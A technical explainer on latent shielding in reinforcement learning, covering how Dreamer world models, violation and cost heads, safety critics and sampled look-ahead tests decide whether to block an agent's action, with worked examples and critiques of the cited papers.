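# Latent shielding: screening a reinforcement learning agent's actions with rollouts imagined in a learned world model

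## Shields, world models and imagined rollouts

Latent shielding is a safety method for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Before the program acts, a component called a shield simulates what would probably follow and substitutes another action if too many of the simulated futures are unsafe. The simulations run inside a world model, a neural network that learns from the program's experience to predict how the environment responds to actions. The method is called "latent" because the simulated futures are sequences of the compact internal vectors that the network uses to represent situations, and need not contain any images. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced the method, and researchers at Imperial College London have developed it since.

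### The learning loop and the safety rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action, the environment changes state, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. Over many episodes the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into a choice of action, to collect as much reward as possible. The objective usually weights a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This objective does not rule out disastrous actions. As Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent has to try actions to learn their consequences, and some of those trials may do harm. A penalty can discourage harmful actions, but it does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them, even after training.

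The agent seldom sees the whole state. In an Atari game, a common test bed, the state is the content of the console's memory, but the agent receives only the pixels on the screen. Many memory states can produce the same picture. For example, a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of states, actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and an observation function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. To act well in a POMDP, an agent generally needs to remember earlier observations.

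To state what counts as unsafe, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach labels to states. A labelling function $L$ maps each state to the set of simple propositions that hold in it, and the safety rule is a logical formula over those propositions. Their example is a rule for a car:

$$\Psi = \neg\text{collision} \land (\text{red-light} \Rightarrow \text{stop})$$

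The agent must avoid collisions and stop at red lights. A state labelled {red-light, stop} satisfies this rule, and so does a state with no labels, because the agent has to stop only when the light is red. A state labelled only {red-light} breaks it. A violation is a time step at which the environment's state breaks the rule.

The agent receives the labels along with each observation, so a person or program must be able to judge states as they occur. This requires less than knowing the dynamics, because recognising a collision is much easier than predicting one. The agent should earn as much reward as it can with as few violations as possible, both during and after training. Where these two aims conflict, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) prioritise reducing violations over increasing reward in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*.

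A formula like $\Psi$ applies to one state at a time, but some rules depend on history. For example, a rule in the Atari game Seaquest might require a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) handle such rules in *RECREG* with a finite automaton, a state machine that tracks how far a sequence of labels has progressed towards a violation.

### What a shield is, and what it needs

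A shield checks each action the agent proposes against a model of the environment and a safety rule, and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The task policy, which learns to maximise reward, proposes actions, and a backup policy supplies the replacements. Because the shield checks every proposed action, its protection does not depend on the task policy having learned to behave safely. Koenighofer and colleagues call this post-shielding, as opposed to pre-shielding, where the agent gets a list of permitted actions before it chooses.

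*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the classical method, in which an algorithm computes the shield from a written specification and an abstract model of the environment. A person can write such a model for a delivery drone on a map of grid cells. It might state that if the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the next cell with probability $p$ and the wind pushes it into a building with probability $1-p$. Such a model rarely exists for a game that the agent sees as a stream of colour images. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues named the need for some approximate model of which actions are unsafe as the main downside of their approach.

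When the environment is a computer program, a shield can use the program itself as its model. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) lets the shield query the game's simulator and search ahead for unsafe states. The dynamics are exact, but in the worst case the search covers every path up to the chosen depth, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With all 18 Atari joystick actions available, five steps give about 1.9 million paths. The main experiments searched five steps ahead, but one of the rules for the game Bowling requires looking hundreds of frames ahead. The method also requires access to the simulator whenever the agent acts, so it can't be used on a physical robot unless someone has built a faithful simulation of the robot's surroundings.

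Latent shielding replaces the simulator with a learned world model and the exhaustive search with a modest number of sampled futures. But the model can be wrong, and, as He and colleagues acknowledged from the outset, their shield loses the formal guarantees of classical shields.

### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

The world model in this line of work comes from Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents by Danijar Hafner and his co-workers. Its core is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which dates back to *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). The RSSM summarises the history of observations and actions in a latent state with two parts, a deterministic vector $h_t$ and a random vector $z_t$. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the deterministic part carries memory and the random part captures uncertainty. *Mastering Diverse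 Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes one time step of DreamerV3 as follows.

1. **Recurrent state.** A network combines the previous latent state and the last action into a new memory vector, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. **Encoder.** A second network looks at the current observation $o_t$ together with $h_t$ and produces a distribution from which the model draws $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$. This distribution is the posterior: it describes the situation with the observation taken into account.
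3. **Transition predictor.** A third network produces a distribution for the same quantity from $h_t$ alone, $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$. This is the prior, a prediction of what the encoder will report, made without the observation.
4. **Decoder.** A fourth network tries to reconstruct the observation from the latent state, $\hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$.

Further small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a latent shield adds one that predicts violations.

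The reconstruction and reward terms in the training loss penalise latent states that lose information. Other terms penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. DreamerV3 includes this divergence twice. The first term, with weight 1, moves the prior towards the posterior, so that the predictor learns to predict the encoder's output. The second, with weight 0.1, moves the posterior towards the prior, so that the encoder favours predictable features. If the second term were too strong, the encoder could make prediction trivial by discarding most of the image. To further guard against this, training ignores both KL terms once the divergence falls below a small threshold.

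In the grid world that He and colleagues used, each observation is a 64 × 64 colour image, or 12,288 numbers. The latent state has only 230 numbers, 200 in the deterministic part and 30 in the random part.

### Imagined rollouts

Once the prior is close to the posterior, the model can run without observations. Suppose the agent is in a real situation with latent state $(h_t, z_t)$ and considers action $a_t$. The recurrent network computes $h_{t+1}$. No observation exists yet, because the agent has not acted, so the encoder has nothing to work on. The model draws $\hat z_{t+1}$ from the prior instead and uses it exactly as it would have used the encoder's output. The policy reads the new latent state and picks an action, both go back into the recurrent network, and the cycle repeats:

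$$(h_t, z_t) \xrightarrow{\,a_t\,} (h_{t+1}, \hat z_{t+1}) \xrightarrow{\,a_{t+1}\,} (h_{t+2}, \hat z_{t+2}) \xrightarrow{\,a_{t+2}\,} \cdots$$

A sequence like this is called an imagined rollout. The decoder can turn it into pictures for a human to inspect, but they are not needed for the calculation. Each $\hat z$ is drawn at random, so repeated rollouts from the same starting point give different futures, and the share that contain a violation estimates the probability of one. Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors carry forward.

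Dreamer uses these rollouts for training. Each one starts from a latent state in the agent's past experience and follows the agent's current policy, as *Dream to Control* (2019) described for the first Dreamer. In DreamerV3, a rollout lasts 16 steps. Training shifts the policy network, or actor, towards actions that led to high predicted reward, while a second network, the critic, estimates the reward after the last step. The agent therefore does most of its practice inside the model, where a crash causes no real damage.

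When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, however, it does not look ahead. It draws an action from the actor and executes it. A latent shield also uses the world model at this stage, after the actor proposes an action and before the agent executes it.

### Bounded safety

A shield also needs a precise criterion for "safe enough". The one in use descends from Giacobbe and colleagues, who defined safety up to a fixed number of steps. Goodall and Belardinelli gave it a probabilistic form. Fix a policy. Together with the environment it determines how likely each sequence of states, or trace, is from a given starting state. A trace $\tau$ satisfies the rule for $n$ steps if every state along it does:

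$$\tau \models \Box^{\le n}\Psi \quad\text{iff}\quad \tau[i] \models \Psi \ \text{ for all } 0 \le i \le n$$

A state $s$ then satisfies bounded safety if such traces have a total probability of at least $1-\Delta$:

$$s \models \mathbb{P}_{\ge 1-\Delta}\big(\Box^{\le n}\Psi\big) \quad\text{iff}\quad \Pr\big(\tau \models \Box^{\le n}\Psi \,\big|\, \tau[0]=s\big) \ge 1-\Delta$$

This means that if the agent keeps following this policy, it will avoid a violation for the next $n$ steps with probability at least $1-\Delta$. For example, a policy with an independent 1% risk of a violation at each step avoids one for 15 steps with probability $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$, which meets the bound for $\Delta = 0.2$ but not for $\Delta = 0.1$.

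Setting $\Delta = 0$ gives the strict version, in which no possible trace may contain a violation. Checking this may require enumerating every path of length $n$. A positive $\Delta$ makes it possible to check by sampling and leaves the agent some room to explore, which it needs early in training.

The definition does not cover anything after step $n$. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot on a factory floor that looks two steps ahead. It can avoid a vat of acid right next to it, but it may step onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat, because that vat is more than two steps away when it steps on. A state can also fail the test because this particular policy would lead to danger, even if a more careful one could easily avoid it.

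The probability in the definition refers to the real environment. A latent shield can only estimate it from rollouts in the world model, so its decisions are only as reliable as those rollouts.

### From the first latent shield to current world models

The first latent shield, in 2021, ran on a grid world and a simulated car that must stop before a cliff. An Atari version followed in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023). Later that year, Goodall and Belardinelli generalised both into a framework called approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), moved to DreamerV3, and added probability bounds. Their 2024 paper applied the framework to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movement. RECREG, from 2026, still uses DreamerV3's recurrent model for its image-based experiments, but its rollouts differ slightly because they test the proposed action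 followed by the backup policy.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a newer agent whose world model uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, instead of a recurrent network. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone. Training this way is attractive for safety because a half-trained agent never has to act in the real environment, but a shield built this way would still need recordings that contain violations to learn to recognise them.

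The recurrent design is still in use. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares three Dreamer variants with the same recurrent dynamics. One of them, R2-Dreamer, matches its latent state to the encoder's output instead of reconstructing the image as DreamerV3 does, so the decoder in step 4 is common but not necessary.

Two 2026 studies of how accurate world models are give more cause for worry about shields. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the finished world model of a DreamerV3 agent and trained a new policy entirely inside it. In the real game, where results run from −21 to 21, the original agent averaged −5.5 and the new policy −20.9. In some imagined rollouts the ball vanished. Policies trained this way also did worse than the original agents in 23 of the 26 games of a standard Atari benchmark.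 The Pong comparison rests on a single training run per agent, but the drop is large and recurs in four other world-model agents. A possible explanation is that the model needs to be right only near the situations the current policy visits, because new experience keeps correcting it there. Their own follow-up test supports this only in part. If it is true, a shield that rolls out the current policy would be fairly reliable from a familiar state, but dangerous states are often unfamiliar.

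*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) measured the accuracy of rollouts directly on three simple control tasks. DreamerV3 could earn high reward even when its predicted latent states were inaccurate after only a few steps, and predictions deteriorated faster when the models learned from pixels. On a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, pixel-based rollouts diverged from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. The test actions came from a random policy, so the errors may be smaller along the paths a trained agent takes. The models recovered positions well from images but velocities less well, which is a weakness for shielding because judging whether a car will stop in time depends on its velocity.

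## Teaching the world model to predict violations

Dreamer's world model predicts the next latent state, the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues. A shield must also determine whether an imagined state is safe. Safety labels exist only for states the environment has actually reached, so latent shields add a small network, called a head, that predicts from a latent state whether the corresponding real state breaks the safety rule.

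The head only has to recognise a violation when it occurs, because the rollout predicts future states. A head that flags a car only at the moment of impact is still useful, as long as the rollout reaches the impact.

### The violation classifier

He and colleagues used a binary classifier that takes $(h_t, z_t)$ and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The agent stores one extra bit with each real step, $\lambda_t$, which is 1 if the step is a violation and 0 otherwise. The classifier learns to predict this bit while the rest of the world model trains, using a single combined loss:

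$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{violation}}$$

The first three terms come from Dreamer. The fourth is a weighted binary cross-entropy. If $p_t$ is the probability the classifier gives to "unsafe", the standard form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{violation}} = -\sum_t \Big[\, w\,\lambda_t \log p_t + (1-\lambda_t)\log(1-p_t) \Big]$$

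He and colleagues set the class weight $w$ to 3, so a mistake on a violating step adds three times as much to the loss as an equally bad mistake on a safe step. Each update used 2,500 stored steps, split into 50 sequences of 50 steps in the grid world and 250 sequences of 10 steps in the car task.

The violation loss also changes the encoder and the recurrent network, because the loss terms share parameters. Without it, the model could drop a small detail that hardly affects the image or the reward but separates safe states from unsafe ones. The violation loss penalises such omissions, although latent states can still lack safety-relevant information.

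The classifier trains on latent states that take the current observation into account, but a shield applies it to states drawn from the prior. Its accuracy carries over only if the KL term has brought the two distributions close together.

The class weight also changes what the output means. Suppose the latent state leaves a true probability $q$ that the real state is a violation. The output that minimises the loss is then

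$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $w = 3$ and $q = 0.25$, this gives $p = 0.5$. A classifier that picks the more likely class will therefore flag a state once the true probability exceeds 25%, instead of 50%. This bias is sensible for a safety component, but an output of 0.5 no longer means a 50% chance.

### The cost predictor

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* replaced the classifier with a head that predicts a cost $c_t$. Its training target is a positive constant $C$ for a real state that breaks the safety rule and 0 for every other state. Goodall and Belardinelli kept this design and set $C = 10$ when they moved to DreamerV3. They argue that a cost lets the agent spread its uncertainty about a violation over several consecutive states.

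For example, suppose a laser in the Atari game Assault is certain to hit the player, but the latent state does not show whether it will hit at step 7, 8 or 9, so the probability of a hit is one third at each of these steps. An unweighted classifier that picks the more likely class would label all three states safe and miss the hit. A cost predictor can output about 3.3 for each state. The shield adds up the costs along the rollout before it decides, so it gets a total of about 10, the cost of one definite violation.

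This argument counts against hard labels more than against classifiers, because a classifier also computes a probability before it picks a class, and a shield could add up those probabilities instead. Goodall and Belardinelli compare whole agents, so their results do not show how much the cost predictor contributes on its own.

Adding up costs also adds up small errors. If the head predicts 0.7 for each of 15 safe states, the total before discounting is 10.5, which is more than the cost of a real violation.

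A predicted cost is also harder to interpret. A perfect head would output $C$ times the probability of a violation, so dividing by $C$ would recover that probability. But training does not guarantee this. As Goodall and Belardinelli note, the prediction can be any real number. With $C = 10$, the head may output 12 or −0.5, which do not correspond to valid probabilities. A prediction of 4 could reflect a 40% chance of a violation or just a poor fit.

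The effect of $C$ also depends on the form of the head. The first Atari version predicted a Gaussian distribution over costs. If the Gaussian's width is fixed, training minimises squared error, so $C$ implicitly weights violations in the loss. Raising $C$ from 1 to 10 makes the squared error from a missed violation 100 times larger.

The DreamerV3 version uses the same kind of output as DreamerV3's reward predictor. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, called bins, and the prediction is their weighted average. Hafner and colleagues designed this output so that the size of the gradients does not depend on the size of the target, which removes the hidden weight. But the average does not show how the probability is spread across the bins. A prediction of 5 may mean that the network puts half its probability near 0 and half near 10, or all of it near 5, a cost that no real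 state has.

### The safety-discount predictor

The predicted costs also train safety critics, which estimate the costs beyond the end of a rollout. With an ordinary discount factor, a critic would count every future violation. Take $C = 10$, $\gamma = 0.997$ and a state followed by violations 40 and 41 steps later. Their discounted costs are about 8.9 and 8.8, or 17.7 together, so the critic would rate this state as worse than one that is a violation now. Bounded safety depends only on whether any violation occurs, so the second one should not count.

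The 2023 design therefore adds a second head, the safety-discount predictor, with the target

$$\gamma^{\text{safe}}_t = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } s_t \models \Psi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value of a state is then its own cost plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V_t = c_t + \gamma^{\text{safe}}_t\, V_{t+1}$$

At a violating state, the second term disappears and $V_t = C$, as if the episode ended there. A safe state adds nothing, so its value is $\gamma V_{t+1}$. If the first violation is $k$ steps away, the value is $\gamma^k C$ regardless of how many more follow, so it never exceeds $C$. In the example above, the value falls from 17.7 to 8.9.

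This limit is exact only if the head's output matches its target. If the head outputs half of $\gamma$ at a violating state, later costs still count at half their usual weight. Goodall and Belardinelli write the critic's value as a sum that multiplies each cost by a power of the discount predicted for the same step. Taken literally, this would multiply the cost of a violation by zero, except at the first step. The recursive form above avoids this problem, and the training targets in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents* follow that form.

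The safety-discount predictor is a binary classifier of violations, so it does the same job as the 2021 classifier. The model now predicts the same fact twice, once as a cost and once as a class. The second head could supply the probability that the cost lacks, but its role in the design is to stop the critics from overestimating. The full loss for the first Atari version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{discount}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe-discount}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-B}}$$

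Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{discount}}$ trains the predictor of ordinary episode endings, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-B}}$ is Dreamer's KL term, weighted differently in its two directions.

In their 2024 paper on Safety Gym, Goodall and Belardinelli list the cost predictor among the model's components but no safety-discount predictor. They define the critic's target with the ordinary discount factor, so later violations add to the value, which can exceed $C$. The paper's pseudocode assigns cost $C$ to safe states and 0 to violations, presumably by mistake, since the main text assigns them correctly.

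### A label for every real state

Both designs need a label for every real step the agent stores. He et al. liken these labels to a second, binary reward signal.

Part of the labelling can be automatic. He et al. write their rules in a temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. In the grid world, the rule is that the agent must not be in a red square until the episode ends. A standard technique called progression updates the rule after each step and detects when it is broken. A person only has to supply a test for the basic facts, such as whether the agent is in a red square.

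The shield needs no labels when it acts, because the trained head predicts them. But the head is trained on labels, so if the labelling function misses a kind of accident, the head learns to classify such accidents as safe.

The head is also specific to one rule. In the DreamerV3 experiments, the rule for Seaquest forbids being hit, running out of oxygen, and surfacing without a diver. All three violations produce the same cost, so the head does not distinguish between them, and frequent violations can outweigh rare ones in the training data. The agent stores only the cost, not the individual labels, so changing the rule would require relabelling the stored experience before retraining the head.

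### Learning from violations that have already happened

A head cannot learn to recognise violations from data that contain none, so without earlier recordings, the agent has to commit violations before the shield can predict them. He et al. call this a necessary sacrifice unless pre-training is possible. In the grid world, their agent began with five episodes (2,500 steps) of random actions.

An untrained classifier may also label every state unsafe. The shield would then keep the agent from exploring, so the agent would not collect the experience needed to correct the classifier. He et al. therefore left the shield off at first, as a later section describes.

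These early violations lose the player at most a few lives in an Atari game, but the same procedure could cause collisions on a physical robot. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method offers few guarantees early in training and suggest starting from offline or expert data, though they did not test this. Expert data would help the model learn how the environment behaves, but experts seldom break the rule, so their recordings may contain few violations to learn from.

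### When violations are rare

Even when the data contain violations, safe steps usually far outnumber them. Suppose one step in 1,000 is a violation. A classifier that always predicts "safe" is right 99.9% of the time but useless for shielding. Giving violations a class weight of 3 helps only a little, because safe steps still carry 999 of every 1,002 units of weight. If the classifier could not tell states apart, its best constant output would rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%. A weight of 999 would give the two classes equal influence, but then the classifier would flag any state with more than a 0.1% chance of being a violation.

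The cost predictor has the same problem. With $C = 10$, a Gaussian head that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 0.1. The best constant prediction, 0.01, lowers this only to 0.0999. To do much better, the head has to identify the rare violating states. Goodall and Belardinelli do not mention a class weight, and they implement the cost predictor exactly like the reward predictor.

This matters more when violations are hard to recognise. In the grid world, the agent is a green square and the unsafe squares are red, so a few examples may be enough. Recognising a weapon about to overheat, or a collision that depends on speed, may take many more.

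One violation in 1,000 steps is a realistic figure. In Goodall and Belardinelli's single training run on the game KungFuMaster, the shielded agent committed 10,936 violations in 10 million interactions, or about one in 914. DreamerV3 without a shield committed one in 23. On DoubleDunk, a basketball game, the rate was about one in 11 without the shield and one in 151 with it. An effective shield therefore makes the imbalance worse, because it leaves fewer violations for training the head that predicts them.

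The way the agent samples its memory adds to the problem. In these experiments, each training batch contained 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 steps in total. If one step in 1,000 is a violation, a batch contains about one violation on average. If violations were independent, about 36% of batches would contain none. In practice violations often come in clusters, so even more batches have none. The memory also holds only a million steps. If the oldest experience is removed first, by the end of a run of 10 million interactions the agent has lost everything from the first nine million, including the period when violations were most frequent. The head could then gradually get worse at recognising violations that the agent no longer commits. Goodall and Belardinelli report violation counts, but we can't tell from these whether this happened.

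### The ten-step comparison

The violation loss might also improve the world model overall. He and colleagues examined this in the grid world with three trained agents: Dreamer without a shield, Dreamer with a shield that searches the real simulator, and their own agent. Each agent started from the same observation and followed the same fixed sequence of ten actions inside its own world model, and the decoder turned the latent states into images. He and colleagues judged their own agent's images the best, with accurate predictions for all ten steps.

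The paper offers two possible explanations. The violation loss may encourage the model to represent unsafe states accurately. Alternatively, the agent with the simulator-based shield may have made poor predictions because it never entered an unsafe state and so never learned what one looks like. But the second explanation cannot explain the unshielded agent's poor predictions, since that agent entered unsafe states more often than the latent-shielded one.

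The evidence that the violation loss helps is weak. He et al. show only one starting point and one sequence of actions, and they judged the images by eye. Each agent had also collected its own training data, so the loss was not the only difference between them. A proper test would be to train two models on the same data, one with the violation loss and one without, and compare their errors over many rollouts. The effect might also be small, because the observation loss covers 12,288 numbers at each step and the violation loss covers a single bit.

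Even a clear improvement in the images would not show that the shield works better, because the shield relies on the violation classifier, which can misjudge a state that decodes into a convincing image. In the grid world, the shield looked only two steps ahead, so it did not use the predictions for step ten, however accurate they were.

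## The look-ahead test that accepts or rejects an action

The violation classifier and the cost predictor each score one imagined state at a time. To accept or reject a proposed action, the shield must combine these scores along each imagined rollout and then across all the rollouts. The simulator-based shield that preceded latent shielding made this decision by exhaustive search.

### Searching every future in the simulator

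Bounded prescience shielding, which Giacobbe and colleagues describe in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, accepts an action if at least one continuation avoids a violation for $H$ steps. The continuation may use any sequence of actions, including ones the agent's own policy would never choose.

1. Run the agent's policy forward in the simulator for $H$ steps. If no violation occurs, execute the policy's action.
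2. Otherwise, go back to the current state and search other paths. Execute the action the policy likes best among those that begin a safe path.
3. If there is no safe path, execute the policy's original action.

Because of step 1, the shield usually simulates only one path. The exponential search begins only when that path contains a violation. The shield stores unsafe paths from one time step to the next to avoid exploring them twice.

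One safe path is enough to accept an action because Atari games are deterministic once they have started. After the agent takes the first action on the path, the rest of the path is still available. In a random environment, a safe path is weaker evidence that the action is safe, because the agent may need luck to follow it.

The method works well for violations that the agent can still prevent at the last moment. In Assault, the player's weapon overheats after too many shots, but the agent can prevent this by holding fire, even in the frame just before. With a five-step search, both agents that Giacobbe and colleagues shielded obeyed all rules of this kind without retraining. But one of them, a deep Q-network, broke 26 of the 43 rules in every test run, with or without the shield.

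### Sampling futures in the world model

He et al. named their latent version approximate bounded prescience shielding. It samples $N$ rollouts from the world model and estimates how often the task policy would cause a violation after the proposed action, rather than looking for a safe continuation as the earlier version did.

```
INPUT: latent state (h, z), proposed action a, horizon H,
       number of rollouts N, threshold θ

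unsafe = 0
repeat N times:
    roll the world model forward H steps from (h, z):
        the first action is a
        each later action is the task policy's choice plus noise
    if the classifier labels any of the H states unsafe:
        unsafe = unsafe + 1

if unsafe / N > θ:  execute a replacement action
otherwise:          execute a
```

The shield sampled only 10 rollouts of 6 steps in the car task and 20 rollouts of 2 steps in the grid world. Goodall and Belardinelli later gave latent shielding's horizon as 15, but in the 2021 experiments that was the length of the rollouts used to train the policy.

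With so few rollouts, chance has a large effect on the decision. In the car task, $N = 10$ and $\theta = 0.15$. One unsafe rollout gives a share of 0.1, which passes, and two give 0.2, which triggers an override. Suppose the true probability of a violation, according to the world model, is 30%. The shield accepts the action if it happens to draw no unsafe rollouts or just one:

$$0.7^{10} + 10 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{9} \approx 0.028 + 0.121 \approx 0.15$$

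So the shield accepts an action with twice the threshold hazard about 15% of the time. It also rejects an action with a 5% hazard, which is well within the threshold, about 9% of the time. With ten rollouts, the share of unsafe rollouts can only be a multiple of 0.1, so any threshold from 0.1 up to just below 0.2 produces the same decisions.

The agent repeats the test at every step, which helps if the danger develops slowly. If the samples are independent, a 30% hazard that stays within the horizon for three steps goes undetected in all three tests with probability $0.15^3$, or about 0.3%. Repetition does not help against mistakes in the model. If the classifier fails to recognise a certain kind of violation, it will probably fail again at the next step.

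For the grid world, the paper's text describes a threshold that falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.125 during training, but its table of settings lists 0.15. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of being unsafe in each of 20 rollouts. At a threshold of 0.5, the shield overrides the action only if at least 11 rollouts are unsafe, so it accepts the action about 98% of the time. At 0.125, three unsafe rollouts are enough for an override, and the shield accepts the action about 4% of the time. At 0.15, three unsafe rollouts exactly equal the threshold and still pass, so the shield accepts the action about 11% of the time. A falling threshold gives the agent a lot of freedom early in training, while the world model is still poor, but during that period the shield blocks only actions that look very dangerous.

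### The conveyor belt

More rollouts would make the estimate more precise but would not extend the horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli's example of a factory robot shows why the horizon matters. Suppose a conveyor belt has five squares, ends in a vat of acid, and carries the robot forward one square per step whatever the robot does. If the robot steps onto the belt now, it reaches the acid at step 6.

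A shield with a two-step horizon simulates only the first two squares of the belt, finds no violation, and accepts the action. The acid first appears in a rollout when the robot is on the fourth square, and by then every action leads into the vat. Bounded prescience shielding has the same problem, even though it searches exhaustively. From the fourth square, it finds no safe path and executes the original action. As He and colleagues point out, a classical shield avoids this problem because its horizon is effectively infinite.

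A learned model's errors build up with every step, so longer rollouts are less reliable. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* instead adds a safety critic's estimate at the end of each rollout to account for what may happen afterwards.

On the belt, with $C = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.997$, an accurate critic assigns a value of 10 to the acid, 9.97 to the fifth square, 9.94 to the fourth, and so on down to 9.85 for the first. A two-step rollout that begins beside the belt ends on the second square, where the value is 9.88. This is almost the full cost of a violation, so the shield can reject the action while the robot can still stay off the belt.

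Like the violation heads, the critic depends on past violations. Without earlier recordings, the robot will probably fall into the vat at least once before the critic can protect it.

### The test in approximate model-based shielding

The AMBS test combines sampled rollouts, predicted costs and safety critics. It uses a short imagination horizon $H$ for the rollouts and a longer look-ahead horizon $T$ for the safety criterion. In pseudocode, Goodall and Belardinelli's version for DreamerV3 is:

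```
INPUT: latent state (h, z), proposed action a, imagination horizon H,
       look-ahead horizon T, number of rollouts m,
       tolerated violation probability Δ, estimation error ε

safe = 0
repeat m times:
    roll the world model forward H steps from (h, z):
        the first action is a
        the task policy chooses each later action
    cost = c_1 + γ c_2 + ... + γ^(H-2) c_(H-1)
           + the smaller of the two critics' values at step H
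    if cost < γ^(T-1) · C:
        safe = safe + 1

if safe / m ≥ 1 − Δ + ε:  execute a
otherwise:                execute the backup policy's action
```

The original formula takes the discount from the world model's prediction of whether the episode continues. As long as the episode continues, the weights are the powers of $\gamma$ shown here.

The cut-off $\gamma^{T-1}C$ is the discounted cost of a single violation at step $T$. An earlier violation has a higher discounted cost because it is discounted less. So if all predictions are exact, a rollout whose discounted cost is below the cut-off contains no violation up to step $T$. A rollout whose only violation comes after step $T$ is also below the cut-off and passes, which is correct because bounded safety does not cover that violation.

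For $C = 10$, $\gamma = 0.997$ and $T = 30$, the cut-off is about 9.17. In the earlier example of violations 40 and 41 steps away, the safety-discount predictor lowers the critic's value from 17.7, which is above the cut-off, to 8.9, which is below it, so violations outside the horizon do not trigger the shield.

The Atari experiments used $H = 15$, $T = 30$, $m = 512$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.09$. At four frames per step, thirty steps are 120 frames, or about two seconds of play, which is too short for the Bowling rule.

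These settings make the test much stricter than the nominal 10% tolerance ($\Delta = 0.1$) suggests. The safe share must be at least $1 - 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99$, so the shield rejects an action if more than 5 of its 512 rollouts are unsafe. An action with a 1% predicted chance of a violation passes about 59% of the time. At 2% it passes about 6% of the time, and at 5% less than once in a million tests.

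The margin $\varepsilon$ protects against underestimating the risk, and a later section covers the guarantee it provides. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* notes that this margin can make the agent too cautious, and considers subtracting $\varepsilon$ instead of adding it. Subtracting it would lower the required safe share to 0.81, and the shield would allow 97 unsafe rollouts instead of 5. Goodall and Belardinelli chose the more cautious option of adding $\varepsilon$.

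The first Atari version also let the task policy choose every action in a rollout, including the first, instead of starting with the proposed action. The test therefore evaluated the current state, not the action that the agent was about to take. Suppose the policy has a 0.5% chance of choosing an action that is certain to cause a violation, and its other actions are all safe. On average, fewer than three of the 512 rollouts begin with the unsafe action, so the state passes about 95% of the time. The agent then draws its real action from the same policy, and nothing stops it from taking the unsafe one. The DreamerV3 version begins every rollout with the action that the policy has proposed, so all 512 rollouts fail if that action is the unsafe one.

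### How the safety critics learn

The safety critics learn from imagined rollouts of the task policy, like the critic that estimates Dreamer's reward. Each rollout lasts 15 steps, and the heads predict a cost and a safety discount for each step. Working backwards from the end of the rollout, the algorithm then computes a target value for each state:

$$V_t = \hat c_t + \hat\gamma^{\text{safe}}_t \Big[(1-\lambda)\,\min\{v_1'(\hat s_{t+1}),\, v_2'(\hat s_{t+1})\} + \lambda\, V_{t+1}\Big]$$

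The parameter $\lambda = 0.95$ controls how much the target relies on costs later in the same rollout rather than on the critics' estimate for the next state. The last step has no later costs, so its target uses the critics' estimate alone. A violation can therefore affect the targets for many earlier steps in one update. On the conveyor belt, one rollout that reaches the acid raises the targets for all the squares before it. In the first Atari version, both critics minimise the squared difference between their output and the target. (The paper prints $\hat s_t$ inside the minimum, but its matching formula for the reward critic has $\hat s_{t+1}$, which is the standard form.)

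The functions $v_1'$ and $v_2'$ are slowly changing copies of the two critics. After each update, each copy moves 0.5% of the way towards its critic in the first Atari version, and 2% in the DreamerV3 version. Without them, each critic's training targets would shift whenever the critic changed, which could make training unstable.

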